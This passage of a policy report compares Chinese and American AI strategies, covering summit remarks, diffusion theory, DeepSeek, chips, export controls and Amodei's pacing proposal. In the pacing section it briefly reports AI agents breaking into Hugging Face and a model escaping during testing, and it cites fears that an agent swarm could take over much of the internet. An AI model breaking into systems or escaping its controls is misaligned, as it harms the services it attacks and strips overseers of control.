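But Tang made a similar choice at about the same time. In 2019 his Tsinghua group was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two ways of handling linked facts, but it paused both and moved everyone to large models. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model from a project Tang led. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though parameter counts are a poor guide to ability, especially across different designs. A prominent Chinese team had therefore chosen the right direction more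 than a year before ChatGPT and still didn't produce it, so choosing early may have been necessary but wasn't enough.

Li also praised Anthropic for concentrating on business customers, coding and agents instead of trying to do everything its competitors did. This was a different kind of choice, about which problems to solve with a known technology. If it counts as strategic direction, China has plenty of room to choose well without inventing a new paradigm.

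### Followers and leaders at AGI-Next

Li's last question was how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, and what that would take.

Yao thought the chance was quite high. He named practical obstacles, including lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), then complained that too few Chinese researchers bet on new paradigms and that "people still prefer to work on safer problems". Pretraining is safe in this sense because everyone knows it works, while nobody knows how to do long-term memory or continual learning, or whether they can be done.

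The often-repeated line that Chinese teams are "great at executing efficiently" comes from Geopolitechs' introduction. Yao himself made the narrower claim that once a paradigm exists, Chinese teams can do better locally with few chips and high efficiency.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. He agreed that Americans take more risks, citing the wealthy Americans who kept funding early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents. But his first explanation was compute. He said that the United States had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much, and that American laboratories devoted a huge amount of it to the next generation of research, while his team used most of its compute just to meet delivery commitments.

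Tang accepted that China was behind in research, particularly in company laboratories, but he said people born in the 1990s and 2000s, such as Lin and Yao, were now willing to do very risky work. He thought the government could help by improving the business environment, so that people like Lin could spend more time on research and less on delivery work. He said nobody should wait for perfect conditions.

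These are three insiders' impressions, and two of them had reason to be gracious to their hosts. One counterexample is Kimi Linear, a model design that Yang Zhilin of Moonshot presented at the same summit. He said it beat the standard attention mechanism on long tasks and ran six to ten times as fast. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that scarce resources and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on different lines of progress from the Americans. On that view, counting only American-style breakthroughs would miss some of China's new directions.

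Following may also be a temporary stage for China. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) starts from the economist Alice Amsden's finding that countries which industrialise late learn by imitation before they innovate. Yao similarly said that OpenAI had started on this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so much of the difference in research culture might just come from the later start.

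None of the three blamed poor thinking at the top. Yao pointed to the economy, the business climate and culture, and Tang to a lack of free time. Their remedies would help more people at the bottom try more things. The argument's biggest gap is that even if China has too few people who choose new directions, a wiser central plan might not produce more of them.

### Who does the choosing

Most of the evidence in this argument concerns laboratories, which decide what model to train and what method to trust. Governments instead decide what to fund, who gets scarce chips, what schools teach and which industries come first. No government told OpenAI to scale up transformers, and China's state AI fund invested in DeepSeek only after R1 had made the company famous. Evidence that a laboratory gained from a bold choice doesn't show that Beijing would gain from making bold choices for laboratories.

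RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that innovation at private companies drives most of the growth in Chinese AI. The report says state support for research, talent, computing and applications will probably speed up progress, but that some of it is wasteful, including the inefficient way chips reach companies. This suggests that top state officials could improve chip distribution without knowing anything about the next AI paradigm.

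Mistakes are also harder to reverse in a national plan than in a company. Zhipu dropped its bet on chat in less than two years because a few people could meet and change their minds. A national plan commits ministries and provinces for five years, and officials who have built their careers on it have little reason to report that it was wrong. Beijing has too few technical experts without a stake in the outcome, which makes such a mistake more likely.

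The state has nevertheless made at least one large strategic choice on AI. An essay in American Affairs suggests that Chinese leaders may promote open models and applications because they have made a sincere and well-founded judgement about where AI's benefits will appear. It warns Americans against assuming that China has simply settled for less than the frontier. If the essay is right, AI+ is itself a strategic direction, one that calls for execution. People who say that Beijing should think harder about direction may only mean that it should have chosen a different one.

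### Kai-Fu Lee's age of implementation

The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee took nearly the opposite view in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). According to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *Book review* (2020), he argued that AI was moving "from discovery to implementation" and from expertise to data. Brilliant researchers with new ideas had held the advantage in the age of discovery. Lee thought deep learning had supplied the main idea, so the advantage would now go to the engineers and entrepreneurs who applied it. According to a review in Fortune (2018), he also considered vision and moonshots overrated.

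Lee thought this favoured China because of its huge population, its tireless entrepreneurs and the data its people generate on their phones. That November, he told a conference that the race was over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better", Fortune reports. According to Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*, he repeated the point at Stanford, saying the question was who could build fastest.

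Lee's claim that discovery was over was badly timed. OpenAI released its first GPT model the same year, and the most valuable advances of the next eight years came from large language models, which were barely known when he wrote. The engineers best placed to apply the deep learning of 2018, for instance in face recognition, didn't lead the development of these models. Lee founded 01.AI in 2023 to build foundation models, which suggests he no longer thought discovery was over.

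He could still be right about other periods. If model designs stop changing much, everyone will have the same ideas and execution will decide who wins. Tang and Yao both expect further changes, such as models that keep learning after training. Whether direction matters more than execution therefore depends partly on how close AI is to another big discovery, and confident predictions about that are often wrong.

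### Jeffrey Ding's diffusion theory

Ding also plays down invention, but he reaches a much gloomier conclusion about China. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which nearly every industry can use. No country can keep all the inventions in such a field to itself. He argues that the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy gets the largest rise in productivity and, over decades, becomes the leading economic power.

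The mechanism is education, because firms can't adopt a technology without ordinary engineers who know how to adapt it. A country therefore needs many competent people more than a few geniuses. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding contrasts this view with the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries.

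To test his theory on China, Ding used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the UN's intellectual property agency. He sorted its indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of the top universities and the research spending of the biggest companies. The diffusion group includes links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower average is better.

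| Average world rank | Innovation | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

By these numbers, China nearly matched America in creating technology but was far behind in spreading it. Ding calls this a "diffusion deficit" and compares China to the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overestimate its economic prospects.

Ding's view is nearly the reverse of Yao's complaint, and much of the conflict comes from their different uses of the word "execution". Yao means engineers in a good laboratory improving a model, while Ding means a small factory in Henan using it. China can be very good at engineering and poor at adoption, so a top-level planner who heard only that "China executes well" would miss the adoption problem.

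Ding's figures have weaknesses. He decided which indicators belonged in which group, and the data is six years old. One of his other measures counts universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–21 and the United States had 159. The threshold is low, and the measure doesn't account for how many students each university teaches. Minval Politika's Russian summary of a late 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* gives newer figures of 38 for China and 150 for the United States. The gap has narrowed slightly, but at that rate it would take decades to close.

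The number of people using AI in China looks like evidence against him. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed* (2026) reports that more than 600 million Chinese used generative AI in December 2025, up 142% in a year. In March, crowds queued in Beijing and Shenzhen for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent by an Austrian developer. The newsletter China Innovation Watch points out that China's generative AI users make up 42.8% of its population, compared with 54.6% of working-age adults in the United States. The Chinese percentage counts small children in the population and the American one doesn't, so comparing the two can't show which country is ahead.

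Ding's theory is about firms. According to Minval Politika, the *Foreign Affairs* article finds that American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and that enthusiasm for OpenClaw faded because of security holes and disappointing performance. Asking a chatbot what to cook does little to raise national productivity. But people who use AI at home may also push their employers to adopt it, so the consumer figures have some relevance.

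Ding is sceptical of central direction. He told *China Leadership Monitor* that central planning can spread something like high-speed rail, but that small and medium-sized businesses adopt general-purpose technologies for market reasons. He thinks China will do worse the more it returns to a Party-led model. But his alternative also requires strategic direction from the top, since he wants governments to spend more on broad technical education and focus less on research budgets.

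He also limits his claim to long-run economic growth and says it has less bearing on prestige, control of supply chains and military power. If superintelligence gave its owner a military advantage within a few years, his evidence about electricity and computers wouldn't apply.

### DeepSeek's models of 2025

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a useful test because both sides can cite it as evidence. OpenAI had shown with its o1 model in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could train a model to reason at length before answering. R1 did something comparable about four months later, and DeepSeek published the method and the weights.

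R1 fits Yao's description very well. OpenAI demonstrated the goal, and a Chinese team reached it quickly with fewer chips. Superb execution brought Chinese models close to the front, but almost two years later they were still months behind.

R1 also shows how much execution can achieve. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model, V3, for about 6 million dollars, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research, failed experiments or buying the chips. Even so, Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value in a day. Lee could fairly say that investors that week cared more about better implementation than about invention.

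DeepSeek's decisions are hard to sort into direction and execution. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. That design saves a lot of computing, so it counts as execution by the definition used here, but it was also a technical path that many other teams hadn't chosen. Yao praised DeepSeek for caring less about benchmark scores than about the right thing to do. This is good evidence that a laboratory can choose well while following someone else's paradigm, so the fourth step of the argument separates direction from execution too sharply.

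What happened next inside China supports Ding. Hospitals, local governments and state companies announced in early 2025 that they were adopting DeepSeek. A few months later the title of an issue of his newsletter (Ding, in *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*) summed up the results. Minval Politika's summary gives some details. Many institutions bought stand-alone machines with the model installed and never connected it to the software they used every day. Small hospitals found that they had no system for collecting the data the model needed, and some rural ones still kept patient records on paper. A more original model wouldn't have helped them. (The *Foreign Affairs* article uses several of Ding's own measures, so it isn't independent support for his theory.)

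### Do chips explain the gap better?

Estimates of America's advantage in compute vary. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Wang puts American capacity at about seven times China's. 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 times, and Lin gave a range of 10 to 100 times. These estimates probably count different things, but even the lowest is large enough to make strategy look like a secondary explanation.

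A chip shortage can't explain why ChatGPT came from San Francisco. The American export controls began only a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and until then Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. OpenAI's choice of direction and the money behind it better explain how the lead began.

Chips are a much better explanation for why the lead has lasted. Practitioners quoted in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) say Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies still train frontier models mostly on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad.

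Lin's point about delivery shows how strategy and chips combine. Suppose an American laboratory has 10 units of compute and spends half on new research, while a Chinese one has 1 unit and spends a fifth. The American laboratory then has 5 units for research, 25 times the Chinese laboratory's 0.2. If the Chinese laboratory also spent half on research, the ratio would fall to 10. In this invented case, a better strategy closes part of the gap, but the remaining tenfold difference comes from chips.

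Chips also affect who finds the right direction. Lin remarked that rich laboratories sometimes waste chips training things that turn out not to be useful. Suppose each new idea has a 10% chance of working. A laboratory with enough chips for one large experiment has a 10% chance of success, while one with enough for ten has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the second laboratory discovered a new paradigm, outsiders would praise its judgement, when it may simply have run more experiments. Researchers who can run only one experiment will sensibly choose a safe problem, so the caution Yao describes may be partly a result of the chip shortage.

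Expectations about AI models also influence chip design. Lin said that in 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether AI models would still be transformers in three years, the time it takes to bring out a new chip. He answered that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Models were still transformers in 2024, and he deeply regrets not having pushed the team harder. A firm decision in 2021 might have given Alibaba better chips of its own, though a chip design is of limited use without a factory that can make it.

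Chips better explain the present gap between China and the United States, while direction better explains the differences between Chinese laboratories with similar means. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all had more money than DeepSeek in 2024 and worked under the same export controls, but DeepSeek produced R1. The company was willing to neglect its own chatbot, as Liang Wenfeng later told investors, and this left more people and chips for research.

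### Three earlier programmes

A few large state programmes have run long enough to judge, and they give a more direct test of direction from the top.

| Programme | Goal | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese bomb and satellite, 1955–1970 | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | About 10.7 billion yuan on the bomb up to 1964 | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
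| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason by logic, using many processors at once | About 54 billion yen | Working prototypes, no commercial success |
| Chinese electric vehicles, since 2001 | A competitive industry in new-energy cars | At least 230 billion dollars, 2009–2023 | About 40% of new vehicles sold in 2024 |

Chinese officials still hold up the bomb and satellite programme as a model. Mao Zedong and his colleagues decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped until 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960, during a severe famine. In 1961 leaders argued over whether to continue and decided to do so. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated the cost up to the first test at 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, about two years of the defence budget.

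The persistence came from the top, which supports the argument that direction matters more. But the goal was not a new direction, because four countries had tested atomic bombs before China did. China lacked the means to build one, and a committee under Premier Zhou Enlai spent the last two years before the test coordinating hundreds of factories and institutes. In this report's terms, this was determined fast following, with the state as the only customer. The satellite project also involved some waiting. Mao called for a satellite in 1958, Deng Xiaoping postponed the work in 1959 because it was too expensive, and it resumed in 1965 when the rockets were further along.

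Japan's trade ministry spent about three years studying the future of computing before it started the Fifth Generation project. It chose to develop a new kind of computer, with many processors, that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge and eventually understand ordinary language. The engineers built much of what they had promised, including prototypes with hundreds of processors. But by 1992 ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted specialised ones, and AI research later moved towards learning from data.

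Japan's Fifth Generation computer project best illustrates the first step of the argument, since competent work on the wrong goal produced very little. But it also counts heavily against the conclusion, because the people at the top had thought carefully and were still wrong. The same ministry had done much better in the late 1970s with a programme to catch up with IBM in chip-making, where the goal was clear. Ding adds that Japan's producers of information technology kept pace with America's in productivity, while the industries that used it fell far behind. A successful Fifth Generation computer probably wouldn't have closed that gap.

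The science ministry began a national research programme on electric vehicles in 2001. It covered hybrids, battery cars and hydrogen fuel cells, so the ministry didn't have to guess which technology would win. In 2009 the State Council wanted new-energy cars to make up about 5% of passenger-car sales by 2011. About 8,000 were sold in 2011, less than 0.1% of passenger-car sales. A reviewer that year would have called the programme a failure of planning.

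The early direction stayed much the same over the next decade and gave companies a reason to invest. When that investment paid off depended on execution, as batteries became cheaper, cities built chargers and companies such as BYD learned to make good cars. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that state support totaled 230.9 billion dollars from 2009 to 2023. Some of it went to manufacturers who claimed subsidies for vehicles they hadn't built.

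Electric cars are a common example in this debate. Yao uses them to show that China can overtake once a path is proven, and Lin uses them to show that Americans fund risky ideas earlier. Ding calls the excitement about them a "leading sector" trap, because advances in AI improve electric cars but advances in electric cars don't improve AI. Planners can therefore learn little from the success of electric cars about whether a country can spread AI through its whole economy.

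The programmes support a modest version of the argument. Choosing a goal and sticking to it helps when others have shown that the goal is possible, or when the state supports several routes at once. The programmes give little support to the idea that leaders can pick an unproven technical path by thinking harder, which China's leaders would have to do to find the next paradigm before OpenAI does.

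### Hindsight

Three programmes are a tiny sample, and people remember the bomb and the electric car because they worked. The same Chinese leadership, often using the same methods, also started a crewed spacecraft in 1970 and dropped it within a few years. It worked on missile defence from the 1960s until 1980 without fielding a system. Its 1958 campaign to make steel in backyard furnaces was directed from the very top and contributed to the famine. Including these cases would make central direction look much less reliable.

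Accounts of a company's success can also leave out the bets it abandoned. Those of OpenAI's early vision rarely mention that it closed its robotics team in 2021. Tang told the story of the coding bet just after Zhipu had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If ten laboratories each make a different bet with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds without any special insight, and people will hear from the founder whose bet succeeded. Qian makes a related complaint in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that Americans judging Chinese AI mistake examples for the whole landscape.

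Predictions are a better test, and the summit produced a few. Yao expects OpenAI to lead any new paradigm that arrives in 2027, and Lin's 20% estimate covers the years up to about 2030. If a Chinese laboratory got there first with few chips, that would be strong evidence against both Yao's diagnosis and the view that compute is decisive. An American success would be harder to interpret, because the winner would probably have had both more chips and more appetite for risk.

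## How Chinese and American AI strategies compare

The speakers at AGI-Next judged Chinese AI against American AI, and people in Washington make the same comparison from the American side. Each country has a national plan, companies with their own plans, and officials who disagree with one another, so neither has a single strategy.

The White House released its national plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, a month before China issued its AI+ Opinions. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *White House Unveils Comprehensive AI Strategy*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

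| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Who sets direction** | The Party and State Council set national goals, and laboratories choose most technical paths | Private laboratories choose technical paths, and the White House removes obstacles and controls exports |
| **Goal** | AI throughout the economy, with AGI as something to explore | "Global dominance" for the government, AGI or more for the leading laboratories |
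| **Money and compute** | State funds and less private money, few advanced chips, plenty of power | Enormous private spending, most of the advanced chips, power in short supply |
| **Preparation for failure** | Safety frameworks, filing rules, a mandatory standard in drafting | Company policies, federal testing, a voluntary accord, a few state laws |

### Direction and goals

Laboratories choose most of the technical paths in both countries. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years working between the two, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025. He thinks Washington is wrong to see Chinese AI as a single state-directed effort, because Chinese laboratories spend most of their energy competing with each other.

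The two states differ more in what they do outside the laboratories. Beijing sets adoption targets and expects every province to help meet them, while Washington has no equivalent. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes the American government and Silicon Valley as dependent on each other. The government needs the companies' models, chips and cloud services, and the companies need building permits, export licences and public contracts.

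The two governments' goals are more alike than their slogans. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning the race meant "the world runs on the American technology stack" (everything from chips to models and technical standards), according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Officials who think this way want diffusion, as Beijing does, but they care more about foreign customers, while China's AI+ programme is mostly about domestic ones.

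Other American officials see it differently. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes everything is over if America loses AI to China. Washington therefore has its own unresolved disagreement about AGI, and comparisons of "the American belief in AGI" with "Chinese scepticism" mostly compare American companies with Chinese officials.

### Money, chips and power

In early 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI that year. After the companies reported first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending at about $725 billion, up 77% from 2025.

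No comparable total exists for Chinese companies. Alibaba's commitment of 380 billion yuan over three years comes to about 17 billion dollars a year, roughly a tenth of the average for the four American companies. Alibaba made that commitment in 2025 and may have spent more since. ByteDance, another big buyer of chips, is private and publishes little.

For a wider measure, Cai cites Stanford's AI Index, which put American private investment in AI at about 23 times China's in 2025. She warns that the figure leaves out Chinese government funds and public infrastructure, so it doesn't measure the gap in total investment. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* reports that China spent 23 times less to produce models nearly as good. If this is the same ratio, as seems likely, the article presents a gap in private investment as a measure of Chinese efficiency.

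The lowest estimates put American compute at about seven times China's, and Dan Wang writes for the Hoover Institution that the gap is still widening. China has the advantage in electric power. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none.

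These shortages affect what each side considers good strategy. An American company with money and chips looks for ways to turn more of both into a better model, while a Chinese company looks for ways to get the same result with less. Chan gives the example of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Alibaba can halve the memory some of its models use without making them noticeably worse.

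### What each has prepared for failure

A national AI strategy can fail because people lose control of the technology, or because the technology never repays what they spent on it.

The two governments' documents are similar on the first danger. In its Action Plan, the White House wants the government to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks and to invest in biosecurity. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, adds research on interpretability, or how to find out what happens inside a model. The plan also has a section on responding to AI incidents. Beijing has asked for much the same things, and neither government has set a point at which a laboratory must stop.

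American companies face binding rules mainly from states. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The White House's 2026 proposal for a national framework would pre-empt state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The proposal wasn't law when AGORA collected it in July.

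China is better prepared for progress towards AGI to stall, because a factory that has adopted an inspection model would still have a useful tool. Chan worries that the United States, by contrast, could pull its whole economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI". He points out that data centres already make up a large share of American growth and may hide weaknesses elsewhere. The risk is probably smaller than it was, because businesses now pay American laboratories large sums for models that already exist. China's approach is weaker if the bet succeeds. High adoption of older models would help China little if a self-improving system gave its owner an advantage that a follower couldn't undo.

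### Export controls under three administrations

The Commerce Department controls American exports of sensitive technology, partly through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Cai describes how the purpose of the controls has changed.

| Administration | Main steps | Purpose, in Cai's account |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 2017–2021 | Put Huawei on the Entity List, tightened licensing and investment screening | Keep American technology from particular Chinese firms |
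| Biden, 2021–2025 | Controlled advanced chips and chip-making equipment from 2022, added high-bandwidth memory in 2024 | Limit China's ability to build frontier models at all |
| Trump, since 2025 | Dropped Biden's rule on worldwide chip exports, promoted American AI abroad, relaxed and then moved to tighten chip sales to China | Get the rest of the world to use American AI |

Cai says the Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict control of a few critical technologies. Officials then extended the controls to more equipment, software and memory. She finds more room for executive discretion and deal-making under Trump, but stresses that all three administrations have treated China as America's main competitor in AI.

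The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. Trump's officials dropped it that May. A legal commentary, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), presents the Action Plan as part of the search for a replacement. In the plan, the White House promised stronger enforcement and new controls on the components of chip-making machines. WorldECR's *AI 'Action Plan' paves way for new controls on semiconductor subcomponents* (2025) reports that the White House also wanted to "induce allies" to adopt matching controls. A year later, the Commerce Department still hadn't issued the replacement.

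Meanwhile the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Graylin, writing in spring 2026, cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that none had yet been sold. Beijing had held up sales by making companies seek approval to buy the chips, in order to protect Chinese chipmakers. That November the Commerce Department moved to tighten access again.

Each position makes sense given a particular view of AGI, even though the reversals look erratic. Someone who expects AGI soon, and thinks the first country to build it will dominate, should deny China chips even at a high commercial cost. Sacks and others who doubted that AGI was close wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. In the planning rule, this is a disagreement about *p*, the chance that AGI arrives soon.

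It is hard to say how well the controls have worked. Graylin, reporting from Shanghai for the Asia Society in July 2026, sets out both sides. Supporters can point to the weakness of Huawei's chips and to congressional projections that China won't match the H200 until 2028. Critics reply that Chinese companies train models abroad, link weaker chips into large systems and write more efficient software, and that these adaptations will outlast the controls. Graylin concludes that the controls impose real costs but that further tightening would achieve less and less.

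### Does America lead because it plans better?

The best evidence of American foresight is the chip rule of October 2022. The Biden administration issued it before ChatGPT came out, when few politicians thought much about large language models. Transformer traces the policy to a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and to a few officials who had been concerned about advanced AI for an unusually long time. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. The rule was early action by the definition used earlier, because it restricted the inputs to a capability that nobody had yet demonstrated.

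OpenAI's early bet on scale also required foresight. If "American strategy" includes what American companies do, this was a superb strategic decision.

The opposing case is that companies acted and policy followed. The bet on scale was private, and the chip controls came after American laboratories were already ahead. Policy has also tended to change with the companies that had the government's ear. Transformer links Biden's approach to the ideas of Anthropic and a network of research groups worried about AGI, and Trump's to Nvidia and to investors such as Andreessen Horowitz. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of those research groups.)

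Companies have long told Washington that it is in an AI race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data.

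The second case better explains how the United States got ahead. Many American companies could raise money for different ideas, and some of those ideas worked. Nobody in government had to predict that OpenAI's would. The system could loosely be called strategic because Americans built the universities, capital markets and immigration rules behind it, but most of those are older than any AI policy. The chip controls are the main exception, and successive officials have disagreed about their purpose.

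Wang asks which country has the better strategy. He calls America a "lawyerly society", which protects inventors and their wealth, and China an "engineering state", which can build quickly on a huge scale. He used to think the engineering state was better placed in the long run because it lacked only compute. He has changed his mind over the past year, citing the widening compute gap, China's weak economy, and entrepreneurs who remember what the state did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. These are mostly reasons to prefer America's conditions, and they are little evidence of how well Washington plans.

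### The American argument over pace

"Pacing" means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 for two reasons. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

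His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

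Amodei's reasoning about timing partly resembles wait-and-see. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first called for one, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says researchers can learn from today's models both how AI goes wrong and how to build it well. In the planning rule's terms, he believes *q*, the chance that early safety work is wasted, has fallen sharply.

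He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he also accepts that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, and the measured lag is too short to allow that much extra time. However much they slow down, the time they gain before China catches up equals the lead they started with. If America is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed, the lead lasts 14 months. American laboratories make seven months of normal progress in that time, so they gain seven months for safety work. At a quarter of normal speed, the lead lasts just over nine months and they again gain seven.

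Getting a year or two would therefore take a bigger lead or a Chinese slowdown. Amodei wants to widen the lead through restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese laboratories are fast followers, as Martin Chorzempa says, an American slowdown would leave them with less to follow, and they would slow down too. Chinese companies are comfortable waiting because they believe they can follow, and if they are right, an American slowdown would be safer. Few people in the American debate seem to draw this conclusion.

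Altman agreed with the proposal and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse but would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face.

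In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Dave Karpf objected that the companies shouldn't be the ones to decide. He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had already said that governments should require other companies to take his first step. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That meets part of Karpf's objection, although a company that drafts the rules for its own industry still has a lot of influence over them.

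President Trump rejected restraint. Within two days of the first essay, Axios reported him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he signed a voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

The accord has four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or agreed testing method. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a definition of the new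 term within 60 days.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's proposal, and he has welcomed the accord for that reason. But none of the four layers limits speed, which was the point of his proposal.

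### Two different splits

In the United States, the main participants mostly agree that very powerful AI is coming soon and that the country should stay ahead of China. They disagree about which result of bad timing would be worse. Amodei fears an accident with frontier AI, while Trump fears losing the lead. Cai observes that even the two political parties differ only over how to compete. Republicans worry that early regulation would let China win, while Democrats worry that AI without safeguards would provoke a public backlash that harms innovation.

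Opinion about the future of AI is more divided in China. Scientists, founders and officials disagree about whether AGI is near, whether language models lead to it, and whether the money would do more good in factories. They disagree about *p* and *q* as much as about the consequences of being late.

The calls for restraint also come from different groups in the two countries. Some heads of American laboratories have publicly asked to be slowed down, and the president has refused. No head of a leading Chinese laboratory has made a similar request, and Eric Xu of Huawei suggested the opposite. The warnings in China come mostly from scientists and, increasingly, from official publications. If Beijing decided to slow its laboratories down, it would face fewer legal obstacles than Washington, where competition law hinders Amodei's second step and any statute must pass Congress.

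Cai explains American companies' policy positions largely by what they sell. Nvidia wants to export all but its best chips, Anthropic supports strict controls, Meta defends open models, and start-ups oppose rules that only large companies could afford. Chinese companies' statements also reflect their interests, as when Tencent calls AI a long game. But American companies can lobby against the president's policy in public, while Chinese companies usually have to present their preferences as help in carrying out the Party's.

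### Chinese and American comparisons

The most developed Chinese comparison of the two strategies is Lu Chuanying's *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026). Lu calls the American path "model-centric", meaning that a few companies concentrate resources on improving models and the government supports them with research money, infrastructure and export controls. He calls China's the "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates computing networks, data and places to try out AI so that abilities spread and accumulate.

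Lu sees the Chinese and American strategies as reasonable responses to the same uncertainty. The American strategy offers faster breakthroughs but leaves little room to adjust if the chosen technique reaches a limit. The Chinese strategy is steadier and easier to control, but coordination takes substantial resources and nobody can predict when it will produce a breakthrough.

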